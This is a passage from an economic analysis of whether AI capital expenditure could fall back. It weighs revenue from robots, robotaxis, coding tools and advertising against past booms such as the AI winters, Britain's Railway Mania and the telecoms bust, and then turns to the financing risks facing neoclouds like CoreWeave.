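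The sums are also small. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, under 2% of this year's AI capital expenditure. If factory owners spent the same amount again on AI to run every new robot, AI companies would receive about $17 billion a year.

Companies bought 117,500 mobile robots for transport and logistics in 2025, up 21%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Many customers, especially in the United States, rent robots instead of buying them, which gives suppliers a steady income and lets warehouses try robots without a large upfront payment.

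Machines that handle individual objects are still at an early stage. According to 虎嗅网, Amazon plans to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. But it has dropped at least one new machine within months. In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). In February 2026 it added a note that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though it has kept the underlying technology.

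Humanoid robots are a very small business, with about 7,000 full-size ones sold worldwide in 2025. The federation says most current uses are specialised and often need a human to control the robot remotely, and that the business case is weak, particularly in industry. If a humanoid eventually costs $20,000, manufacturers will have to sell a million a year to take in $20 billion, and only part of that will pay for AI.

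### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are further along, since ordinary customers pay for them every day. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports 15 million rides that year. By early November 2026, the company had about 4,000 vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the research firm Sacra.

Waymo has become a serious competitor in the cities where it operates. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis take about 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

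Even so, Waymo is growing more slowly than it planned. In February its co-chief executive promised more than a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). Waymo was giving half that number in November, so the target looks out of reach. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses detailed figures from California's regulator. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above its best week in April. Between April and September, it stopped using freeways for more than two months.

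Waymo's revenue is tiny by the standards of AI investment. Sacra estimates that it was running at $355 million a year in February. Waymo was giving roughly 400,000 rides a week at the time, so that comes to about $17 a ride. At that price, 500,000 rides a week bring in about $440 million a year. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but the division that contains it had revenue of $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division's revenue rose by only 8% in a year, so some of its other businesses have probably shrunk.

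At $17 a ride, robotaxis would need about 113 million rides a week to take in $100 billion a year. That is more than 200 times Waymo's current number, and would take almost eight years to reach if rides doubled every year. Operators would also have to pay for cars, electricity and cleaning out of the $100 billion before anything was left for AI.

A robotaxi saves the driver's wage but adds other costs. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. The share may have risen because Waymo added cars faster than it found riders. Waymo's remote staff also stepped in about four times per 100 rides. They stepped in about as often per mile as before, which suggests that empty cars need help too.

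Chinese companies are growing quickly from an even lower base. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose by 165% in a year to 119 million yuan, or roughly $17 million, in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*). Some of that revenue came from delivering cars to partners. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October, and its cars drove about 34 million kilometres without a driver in control in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). That is less than two thirds of the distance Waymo drove in California alone.

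### Why a working robot can spread slowly

Timothy B. Lee's explanation in Asterisk for the slow spread of Starship's delivery robots is relevant to the whole robot business. When he first saw the robots at George Mason University in Virginia, he wrote, they seemed about to be everywhere. They didn't need any major breakthrough. He can't say exactly why they haven't spread faster, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that each delivery earned little.

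When margins are thin, a cut in running costs can multiply profit. In an invented example, a $5,000 robot earns $30 a day and costs $28 a day to run. At $2 a day in profit, it would take almost seven years to pay for itself, and few investors would fund thousands of them. If better parts cut the running cost to $20 a day, the profit rises to $10 and the robot pays for itself in under a year and a half. A demonstration wouldn't reveal the difference, because the robot can do the same job in both cases.

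The roboticist Brooks gives another reason for caution in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. Every delivery by one of these food robots involves at least three people: one who puts the food in, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over if something goes wrong. The first two would handle the food even if a human courier brought it, so the extra cost is the operator. The size of that cost depends on how many robots one person can look after.

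Brooks thinks software usually takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. His estimate fits robots much better than chatbots, because a factory has to build each robot before anyone can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic reached about $100 billion in yearly revenue within four years of ChatGPT's release because their customers already owned the computers and phones they needed.

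Lee also expects companies to keep using people alongside machines. He says that for most jobs, a robot simpler, cheaper and tougher than a humanoid can already do 90% of the task, as long as a person brings it the parts. Such a robot is a good product for its maker, but it gives the buyer less reason to pay for an advanced AI model that could handle the remaining 10%.

### Coding, customer service and advertising

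Coding tools have none of these delays, and they have attracted heavy spending. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* reports that Uber used up its yearly budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in four months. Uber then capped employees' use of AI. One of its executives said the spending was becoming hard to justify because there was no clear link between how much AI the staff used and how many useful features customers got.

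Amazon shut down a ranking of employees by AI use after people gave the AI pointless tasks to move up. Spending like this can push current revenue above the formula's ceiling, which holds only once customers know what they are getting for their money, and in a boom many don't. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has since begun charging for its Copilot coding assistant by usage, and according to Axios the change shocked users who saw the true cost of heavy use. Some will presumably use it less.

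There is also reason to think the estimate for software is too low. Yudkowsky's objection about warehouses doesn't apply well to software, because programmers' time makes up much of the cost of a new program and copies cost almost nothing. If that time cost a tenth as much, a small hospital that could never afford its own scheduling program might order one. The software industry could then grow in a way that warehouses can't. Even without that growth, the table's $100 billion for American software is as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn from all their products worldwide.

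Despite his gloomy view of history, Yudkowsky could imagine companies replacing customer service with chatbots and letting the quality fall further. He said they already hated customer service and had outsourced it. Suppose ten million people worldwide answer customers' questions at a cost of $20,000 a year each, or $200 billion in all. If AI can do 60% of the work at 80% less cost, and its sellers keep a quarter of the saving, they earn $24 billion a year. The sellers' share is low because many companies' models can handle a refund, so each supplier has little power to raise its price.

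Advertising works differently, because the companies that sell the advertisements also build the data centres, so they don't have to share the gain with an AI supplier. Google's services, mostly advertising, took in $96.3 billion in the third quarter, according to Hong. If better AI raised that by 5%, Google would take in about $19 billion more a year. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of Google's growth comes from AI, and some of an advertiser's extra spending on Google may come out of its budget for other sites.

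Baidu's results show how a company's AI revenue can grow while its total revenue hardly does. According to 杨, Baidu's AI businesses brought in 13.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than half of the revenue of its general business. This included 2.4 billion yuan, or roughly $340 million, from AI-based marketing services. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure alone rose by 94%, or about 4 billion yuan. But the general business grew by 1%, or about a quarter of a billion yuan, so revenue from the rest of it must have fallen by well over 3 billion. AI may have replaced some of that older revenue, or Baidu may have lost it for unrelated reasons. Either way, Baidu's AI revenue overstates how much revenue it has gained.

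### Whether AI shows up in profits

Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. AI use at work is rising only gradually.

Fewer companies report a financial result. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI had saved them much less than they had projected. Axios quotes Bain's conclusion: "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive." Most of the companies still planned to spend more.

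The three quarters of businesses that, on the Census figure, have yet to start using AI may offer less room for growth than optimists think. Many are restaurants, building firms and hairdressers, which have less use for a chatbot than a software company has. It would be easier to believe that they would follow the keenest users if those users had reported large profits. Axios notes in AI's favour that the companies now complaining are the pioneers, and that they have borne the cost of learning what works.

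AI can be useful even when its customers' profits stay flat. If every parcel company uses AI to cut its costs by 5% and competition makes them all lower their prices by the same amount, their customers gain and the companies' profits don't change. The companies would have to keep buying AI, because any that stopped would have higher costs than its rivals. AI sellers can therefore earn a lot from companies whose profits never rise. But these companies will look hard for a cheaper supplier, which reduces the seller's part in the formula.

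### The total, and how much of it needs larger models

Narrow applications will probably earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together are already at about $100 billion a year, so AI revenue only has to grow to a few times that size. Most of the growth can come from products that customers use now. Robots and robotaxis will contribute little by then; Waymo's revenue, for example, would have to double four times to reach $7 billion.

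The worldwide estimate of $620 billion is less than half of the break-even revenue that five years of trillion-dollar spending would require. Customer service and Google's advertising add only about $40 billion. The gap is uncertain because the estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If the share of tasks and the seller's share of the saving were both 50% larger in every sector, the total would more than double, to about $1.4 trillion, and narrow applications alone could pay for the spending. But AI sellers would then have to keep 60–75% of the saving in most sectors, which is hard to imagine with several strong competitors. The estimate also doesn't account for slow adoption, which would lower the total.

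Much of this revenue doesn't depend on ever larger models. Today's models can take a restaurant order, translate a contract or answer a question about a late parcel. Serving more customers will still require more chips, but companies can add those as demand grows, without building a giant data centre to train the next model.

For robots, the answer depends on what is holding them back. In the Asterisk interview, Lee blames their bodies. Their hands have too little sense of touch, their batteries run down after an hour or two, and their joints wear out. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks their limited intelligence is the bigger obstacle, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better models could make the thousands of existing humanoids useful fairly quickly, and robot makers would have a reason to pay for those models. Amazon's experience gives her view some support.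 Many of Vulcan's failures were planning errors, and another Amazon robot arm, Sparrow, already uses a broadly trained model so that engineers don't have to write rules for each product.

Coding is the largest item in the estimate and the one that depends most on better models. Programmers can switch to a rival's model within minutes, and OpenAI's revenue stalled this autumn after its newest model disappointed customers. No lab can safely stop improving its models while the others continue. But if investors stopped funding larger models at every lab at once, programmers would have nothing better to switch to, and most would probably keep paying for the tools they had.

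## What earlier investment collapses show

Forecasters can use past booms to estimate how often funders abandon a technology that works. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and count how many ended in a pullback. The 30% fall and the two-year minimum can stay the same, but they have to apply to whatever money drove each boom, such as research grants for early AI or construction spending for railways.

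### Machine translation and the first AI winter

In the 1950s and early 1960s, US government agencies paid researchers to make computers translate Russian into English. The agencies later set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the work. In 1966, after the agencies had spent about $20 million, ALPAC reported that human translators were cheaper and more accurate. US government funding for this research then almost disappeared for more than a decade, though a small company, Systran, still delivered a working system to the US Air Force in 1970.

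Other AI researchers lost their funding a few years later. In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) dates the first AI winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 and links it to the mathematician James Lighthill's critical 1973 report for the British government. The programs of the time relied on formal logic, which couldn't cope with the variety of real problems. US officials ended a speech recognition programme at the defence research agency DARPA. According to *AI Winter Sets In*, a short history from DeepLearning.AI, the cuts also made businesses more sceptical and left them with less basic research to build on.

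In both cases, a few officials controlled most of the money, so one bad report could do great damage. AI companies now have many more sources of funding, although four American companies make most of the spending decisions. Neither case closely resembles the narrow-payoff scenario, because AI earned almost nothing at the time.

### Expert systems

The next boom, in expert systems, had real products. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules. One of the best known, R1, worked out which parts belonged in each minicomputer ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors developed systems for their own use, while start-ups sold "shells", which were expert systems without rules.

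Selling shells turned out to be a poor business. Most of the cost of an expert system came from interviewing experts and writing down what they knew, and the customer still had to pay for that. The finished systems were unreliable on cases slightly outside their rules and expensive to keep up to date. Many also handled only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because they spend most of their day on other things.

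The collapse began in 1987 with the specialised computers that ran much of this software. General-purpose workstations and personal computers could do the same job for far less money. The second AI winter lasted until the mid-1990s. None of the four best-known start-ups exists today, and buyers took over two of them in the late 1990s.

Expert systems themselves remained in use. Senator counted titles at a conference that accepted only applications already deployed. In 1989, six of the 30 titles contained the word "expert" and six contained "knowledge". In 1996, four of the 18 contained "expert" and one contained "knowledge". Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. By then rule processing was an ordinary software feature, and few people would have funded it as a step towards machine intelligence.

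### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's Railway Mania was much larger and is far better documented. According to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), Parliament approved 91 miles of new railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846. Approvals then fell to 1,354 miles in 1847 and 8 in 1850.

Construction came later because companies needed about a year to start work and several more to finish. Their spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the government's budget was about £50 million. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7% of GDP. This year's AI capital expenditure is about 0.9% of world output.

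Railway share prices began falling two years before spending did. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Companies kept building through most of that decline because a finished line would earn at least a small return, unlike an abandoned one. Even in 1850, they spent more than in any year before 1845. New investment had almost stopped by the early 1850s, and Odlyzko dates the next railway boom of similar size to the 1860s.

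Meanwhile, railway traffic kept growing. Total revenue, calculated as miles in service times revenue per mile, rose from £7.3 million in 1844 to £15.3 million in 1851. But the network tripled in length, so each mile earned about a third less.

Promoters had told investors that a mile of new line would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10 pence for every pound spent. But a mile usually cost £30,000–40,000, and the new lines mostly brought in £1,000–1,500 a mile each year, or 2.5 to 5 pence per pound, before paying to run the trains. An industry can therefore double its sales in seven years while most of its investors lose heavily.

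Odlyzko argues that misleading accounts only hid the railways' poor returns for a while, though many writers have blamed fraud. Suppose a railway had 250 miles open, of which 100 belonged to unfinished branches. It could use the profit from all 250 miles to pay dividends on only the shares that had funded the other 150, because shares in a branch usually earned nothing until the whole branch opened. Dividends looked healthy until the branches were complete. AI companies' profits can similarly look too high at first, because most of the depreciation on a new data centre comes later.

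The boom had prominent critics, including *The Times*, but investors had reason to ignore them. An earlier railway boom in the 1830s, about half as large, had also ended in a fall in share prices, and sceptics had declared the railways a failure. Odlyzko (2010) explains in *This time is different* that the lines then opened and made good money for their shareholders. People who had sold too early in the 1830s took those profits as a reason to hold on in the 1840s.

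### Telecoms and driverless cars

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies spent around $100 billion, by Odlyzko's estimate, laying long-distance optical fibre to carry internet traffic. European mobile companies spent a similar amount on licences for 3G networks, although that money went to governments and bought no equipment.

Capital spending by US telecoms companies passed $100 billion a year in 2000 and had roughly halved by 2003. Share prices fell from March 2000, lenders became unwilling to refinance companies with large debts, and two of the biggest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Internet traffic kept growing, but far more slowly than the companies had planned for. Better equipment also let each fibre carry much more data, so they needed fewer fibres.

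Senator treats the internet as the model of a boom whose results eventually justified the excitement. He is right about the technology, but investment in the cables still collapsed. The large profits came later and mostly went to companies that hadn't laid the cables. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) points to Google and Facebook, which learned to sell advertising on their services, and to Microsoft, which charged businesses for software.

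Investors began to pull out of driverless cars before the cars brought in much revenue. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, and other carmakers soon made similar investments. In December 2019, the post *Another AI Winter?* described driverless cars as close to a takeoff and as an example of AI progress that didn't look much like a bubble. A reader replied that people had been saying the same for about five years.

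Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022. Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later. Outsiders cannot easily add up the total investment in driverless cars because much of it came from the internal budgets of carmakers and Alphabet. Waymo kept its funding and now leads the business, while carmakers still sell features such as automatic lane keeping.

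### The cases side by side

| Boom | Peak | Size and length of the fall | Trigger | What kept earning money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, US | About $20 million in total by 1966 | Nearly all government funding, for over ten years | The ALPAC report | A few systems, such as Systran |
| Early AI research, US and UK | Early 1970s, total unknown | Deep cuts until about 1980 | Lighthill's report and the end of DARPA's speech programme | Very little |
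| Expert systems | About $1 billion in 1985 | Large but unmeasured, from 1987 to the mid-1990s | Cheaper general-purpose computers and costly upkeep | Systems inside companies, and rules in database software |
| British railways | £44 million in 1847 | Almost all new investment by the early 1850s, with no similar boom until the 1860s | Disappointing revenue on new lines | Passenger and freight traffic |
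| US telecoms | Over $100 billion in 2000 | About half by 2003 | Falling share prices, heavy debt and too little traffic | Internet and phone services |
| Driverless cars | Around 2021, total unknown | Unmeasured, with several large programmes closing between 2020 and 2024 | Slow progress and Cruise's accident | Driver-assistance features, and later Waymo |

Only the railway and telecoms figures are good enough to apply the definition of a pullback with confidence. The AI winters probably meet it too, since people at the time described funding that dried up for years, but nobody knows whether funding for early AI research fell by 40% or 80%.

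The railways come closest to the narrow-payoff scenario. They were useful and their revenue was rising, but investors stopped building because the revenue was too small relative to what they had spent. Telecoms followed the same pattern. In both cases, however, only commercial hopes failed, since nobody expected railways to turn into something far more powerful.

Expert systems are the better match for that part of the scenario. Companies kept the narrow tools but gave up on the broader ambition, which in Japan had included a national programme to build a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers. But expert systems never earned close to hundreds of billions of dollars, even adjusted for inflation. No past case has all the features of the scenario, so a forecaster has to combine evidence from several.

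EconoFact describes a possible "profitability bust", in which AI makes the wider economy more productive but its builders cut back because they can't collect enough of the gain to cover their investment. This is close to what happened in Britain, where cheap transport benefited nearly everyone except the shareholders.

### A simple base rate

All three AI booms before the present one ended in a winter, but that 100% rate is almost no help in forecasting the next five years. It counts a three-year boom the same as a thirty-year one, and people usually consider a boom over only once it has collapsed.

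A hazard rate avoids this problem. It is the yearly rate at which an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The simplest estimate is the number of pullbacks divided by the number of years in which one could have begun, including the years of the present boom.

For AI booms, the count can start with the first public demonstration of machine translation in 1954 and run to 1966, which gives 12 years. Early AI research adds 17 years, from the field's founding workshop in 1956 to Lighthill's report. Expert systems add 7, from 1980 to 1987, and the current wave adds 14, counting from the breakthrough in computer vision in 2012. That makes three pullbacks in 50 years, or 6% a year. The chance of at least one pullback in the next five years is then:

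1 − (1 − 0.06)^5 = 27%

For infrastructure, British railways had four years of rapid growth from 1843 to 1847, and US telecoms had four from 1996 to 2000. Both booms ended in a pullback. The AI data centre boom has lasted four years, since the start of 2023, without one. Two pullbacks in 12 years of rapid growth imply a 17% chance of a pullback each year, or 60% over five years.

Studies of major technologies in general have larger samples but measure share prices rather than investment. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* tested 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found share price bubbles in 73% of them. Bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical or attracted more public attention. But a share price bubble can occur without a pullback in investment. William Quinn, for example, found that British bicycle shares rose by more than 200% in the late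 1890s and then lost over 75%, but those figures don't show how much the makers cut their spending on factories. The table is based on the assumption that half of such bubbles come with a pullback within ten years of an innovation's launch, which means 37% of innovations have one.

| Reference class | Evidence | Yearly rate | Chance of a pullback within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI booms only | 3 pullbacks in 50 years | 6% | 27% |
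| Infrastructure booms only | 2 pullbacks in 12 years | 17% | 60% |
| Major technologies of all kinds | Share price bubbles in 73% of 51 cases, half of them with a pullback within ten years | 4% | 20% |

The choice of class therefore changes the answer by a factor of three, and the assumptions within each class matter almost as much. If every share price bubble came with a pullback within ten years, the estimate from that class would rise from 20% to 48%. If only half did, and the pullback took twenty years, it would fall to 11%. Adding driverless cars to the AI booms, with five years of growth and one pullback, raises that class's estimate from 27% to 31%.

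The infrastructure estimate is the least reliable because it is based on only two events. Even if the cases were a fair sample, two pullbacks in 12 years would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 50% a year. They aren't a fair sample, because historians write more about manias that ruined people than about industries that built steadily. Spending on ordinary cloud data centres grew from about 2010 to 2022 with pauses but no pullback. Adding those 12 years cuts the infrastructure rate to 8% a year and the five-year chance of a pullback from 60% to 35%.

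The 1830s railway boom is hard to classify. It was a success for investors, but Parliament approved so few miles in 1843 that construction may well have slumped before then. Counting the boom as five more years without a pullback lowers the original 60% to 47%, while counting it as a pullback raises it to 62%.

Goldfarb and Kirsch choose their cases more carefully in *Bubbles and Crashes*. They compare 58 technologies, some with bubbles and some without, to find what sets the two groups apart. Bubbles depend on uncertainty about how a technology will make money, a persuasive story about it, inexperienced investors, and companies whose shares are a bet on that technology alone. AI has plenty of uncertainty and a very persuasive story. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave offer investors a fairly pure bet on AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't, because they make large profits from other businesses.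 Those profits could let them keep building for longer than a railway company that depended on its shareholders could.

The infrastructure cases deserve the most weight for a question about capital expenditure because they involve private companies spending large sums on long-lived assets. AI winters involve the relevant technology, but mostly a different kind of funding. With the cloud years included, the infrastructure class gives a 35% chance of a pullback over five years, and the other two classes give 20% and 27%. About 30% is a reasonable starting point, with a wide margin on both sides. This estimate covers any pullback, including cases where AI products sell badly and cases where human-level AI comes first.

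### Robin Hanson's outside view

Forecasters call this reasoning an outside view because it relies on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the present one. Hanson used it when he told AI Impacts in 2019 that the current boom looked like those of the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. In each, he said, people pointed to impressive demonstrations of things machines couldn't do before. He thought AlphaGo was impressive too, but no more out of line with earlier progress than the best past demonstrations. He compared its admirers to people in the 1960s who assumed a machine able to play chess could do anything.

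Hanson's list differs from Senator's, which has no boom in the 1930s and puts the peak of expert systems in the 1980s. There were no electronic computers for most of the 1930s, so Hanson must have meant public excitement about automation more broadly. Waves of excitement are a reasonable reference class for judging whether people are overrating the latest machine. They are less useful for predicting capital expenditure, because most involved very little.

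Hanson had made a firmer prediction earlier, in a December 2016 blog post, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*. He compared deep learning to a new kind of pipe that is worth using only where pipes are very large. He thought deep learning would help a few companies with huge amounts of data, but most firms would do better with simple statistics on cleaner data. To the extent that the boom rested on hopes of remaking the whole economy, he wrote, it "must soon bust".

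Ten years later, there has been no pullback. If the chance of one had been 20% a year, a decade without one would have had only an 11% chance of happening, so the record is strong evidence against "soon". At 6% a year, the rate for AI booms, that chance would have been 54%, so the record is hardly evidence against that rate.

Other warnings from those years also proved wrong. *AI Winter Sets In* mentions observers who feared that the cost of DeepMind, some $570 million in 2018, might shake confidence across the industry. In March 2020, AIhub (2020) brought together seven experts to discuss claims that another winter was close. These false alarms are a reason to discount confident predictions of an imminent collapse, but concluding that a collapse can't happen would roughly repeat the mistake railway investors made after the 1830s.

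Hanson's best-known forecast from this period, about DeepMind's staff, was really a topic he had suggested for conference participants to forecast. The first version of *Another AI Winter?* reported that he had predicted a 20% decline in staff within a year. Hanson replied that the conference organisers had asked each speaker for a topic participants could forecast, and that he chose this one because it was easy to check and relevant to his talk. The blogger still thought Hanson had implied at least a 50% chance, but couldn't recall a clear statement. Another reader put the chance below 15% and offered to bet.

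In 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether DeepMind would shrink by at least 20%, from 836 employees to 668 or fewer, by November 2020 (*By November 2nd, 2020, will 80% or fewer people be employed by*). The 174 forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. The company had grown to around 1,000 people, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, and its staff costs had risen from £398 million in 2018 to £468 million in 2019. FutureSearch reports that they reached £1.01 billion by 2024. Staff costs are the better guide here because DeepMind's accounts don't give the number of employees.

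The outcome is weak evidence about Hanson's broader view, because one year is a short time and DeepMind had a rich parent company that could protect it from a downturn elsewhere. *Another AI Winter?* had predicted slower growth without a decline for that reason. It also predicted that future AI busts would be shorter and milder than earlier ones, because companies find out sooner than universities whether an idea works. The telecoms bust is a reason not to rely on this, since private companies made those decisions too.

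### Whether larger revenue makes this boom different

The most common reply to Hanson is that AI now has customers, not just demonstrations as in earlier booms. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year, around a hundred times what companies invested in expert systems in 1985. *The prospect of an AI winter*, an essay written shortly after ChatGPT's release, called a winter unlikely and noted that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

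Hanson wrote in his 2016 post that if deep learning were about to transform the economy, it should be producing huge new revenue streams across a very wide range of uses. The revenue is now huge, and his comparison with large pipes no longer fits well, because people use the same language model to fix a spreadsheet formula and to write a large program. But the range of uses that bring in substantial revenue is still much narrower than his test requires, with coding well ahead of the rest.

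The reply is a strong argument against a collapse like that of machine translation, which lost its funding because it didn't work well enough for anyone to pay for it. AI is long past that point. The reply is much weaker against the narrow-payoff scenario, in which customers pay and investors leave anyway. British railways, for example, had more passengers and revenue in 1851 than ever before. *The prospect of an AI winter* also predicted that ChatGPT would be profitable within a year or two, but OpenAI as a whole still makes large losses despite all its users.

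Some of the revenue that people cite is also AI investment. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had revenue of $68.1 billion in one quarter, 73% more than a year earlier. Higgins, an analyst quoted in the article, suggested that this time the bubble might be in companies' earnings, which investors usually look to for reassurance that prices are sound. Makers of rails and locomotives presumably also had very strong sales in 1847, during the railway boom. Nvidia's sales are mostly other companies' capital expenditure, so they would fall in a pullback too.

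## What could cut the spending off

The historical base rate gives a rough chance of a pullback but not its cause. Lenders could refuse to fund more building, customers could buy too little, and power companies or local voters could block the sites. A recession could hurt all of these groups at once, or the AI companies could slow down on purpose. Any of these would count as a pullback only if it cut worldwide spending by 30%, and much of the alarming news of late 2026 is about smaller setbacks.

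### Financing

A large technology company first pays for data centres out of its own profits, which requires no outsider's approval. If building costs more than the business brings in, the company can raise money from outsiders, and each new source adds people who can refuse. It can sell bonds, which it must repay whatever happens to AI. It can also set up a joint company with outside investors, and that company may borrow from private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to businesses). Finally, it can sell new shares.

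Even the richest companies now use outside money. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that in one week in October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares, and Elon Musk said that SpaceX, which also develops AI, had completed $40 billion of debt financing.

Joint companies make the debt harder to see. 董's *AI崩盘终极推演* summarises a report by the research firm TS Lombard on Hyperion, Meta's $30 billion data centre in Louisiana. The joint company that owns the site borrowed $27 billion, backed by Meta's promise to rent it for 20 years. Because Meta split that promise into five four-year leases, only a small part of it appears on Meta's balance sheet. TS Lombard estimates the whole industry's hidden liabilities at $1.5–2 trillion.

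JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds, the safer kind, in 2027, up from $368 billion this year. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports that riskier borrowing would add $65 billion and securitised debt another $25–35 billion. From 2027 to 2031, JPMorgan expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on 151 gigawatts of data centres. The industry will need $2.9 trillion of equity, mostly from companies' own cash flow. If that equity is part of the $7 trillion, the industry has to borrow the other $4.1 trillion. That is $820 billion a year, about 50% more than the total borrowing JPMorgan forecasts for 2027.

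But JPMorgan also thinks the debt markets are close to their limit, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026). Private credit funds and banks would have to lend much of the remaining money. They may charge more because AI companies need more capital while savings are falling and interest rates are high, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Is AI crowding out other investment?* points out.

Lenders can pull back quickly. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide sales of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. But the October deals by SpaceX and Microsoft together totaled almost three times September's sales, so strong borrowers could still raise money.

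Shareholders have been selective too. On 19 November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). That is roughly one month of the world's AI capital expenditure, and about a third of what Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic's filing showed that its cash flow had turned positive in the first half of the year. SB Energy, a SoftBank-controlled developer that hasn't finished any data centres, has put its offering on hold, and OpenAI has postponed its own to 2027.

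TS Lombard notes that waves of public offerings have often come near the top of a boom. Going public also forces companies to publish detailed accounts, which may disappoint investors.

### Why neoclouds are exposed first

*Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026) reports that neoclouds, unlike hyperscalers, have no other profitable business to draw on and often have to borrow before they have signed customers. Some of CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded around 18% a year, compared with about 5% for similar US government bonds. In the earlier worked example, raising the return that funders require from 10% to 18% would raise the revenue needed for the first trillion dollars of spending from $300 billion to $380 billion a year.

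CoreWeave also faces a risk because, Parekh reports, it leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the computing for shorter periods. If a customer leaves five years into a 15-year lease, CoreWeave still owes ten years' rent and has to find a new customer for its older chips. It has $72 billion of liabilities for 51 data centres. In October, the price of its bonds implied a more than 60% chance that it would fail to meet its obligations, though its chief executive called the market's moves irrational.

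CoreWeave then sought money from shareholders. The trading firm Jane Street agreed to invest $3 billion, on top of $1 billion in April, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). Nvidia had put in $2 billion earlier in the year. Since CoreWeave buys its chips from Nvidia, some of Nvidia's investment probably returns to it as sales. TS Lombard cites Bank for International Settlements research that found over 55% of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies. Trouble at one of them can therefore reduce the others' sales and funding.

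In December, the research group Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud spending for 2027–2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, or by about $129 billion a year (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*). The analysts blamed expensive financing, permits and slow construction.

The new forecast still has neoclouds spending about $190 billion a year. If they all stopped building, spending would fall by about 13% of the $1.4 trillion that JPMorgan expects the world to spend on AI in 2027. A pullback therefore requires hyperscalers to cut back too. Some hyperscalers might spend more at first, since Meta and Microsoft rent computing from CoreWeave and might have to build their own if it failed.

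Bankruptcies would still make lenders more cautious. TS Lombard expects AI-related debt to reach $2.9 trillion by the end of 2027, with about a quarter of it, or $725 billion, at risk. If borrowers default on 35% of that and lenders recover between a quarter and half of the money, lenders would lose roughly $125–190 billion. TS Lombard thinks the financial system could absorb this, but a bank that has just lost money on one neocloud is unlikely to lend to another.

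### Disappointing revenue

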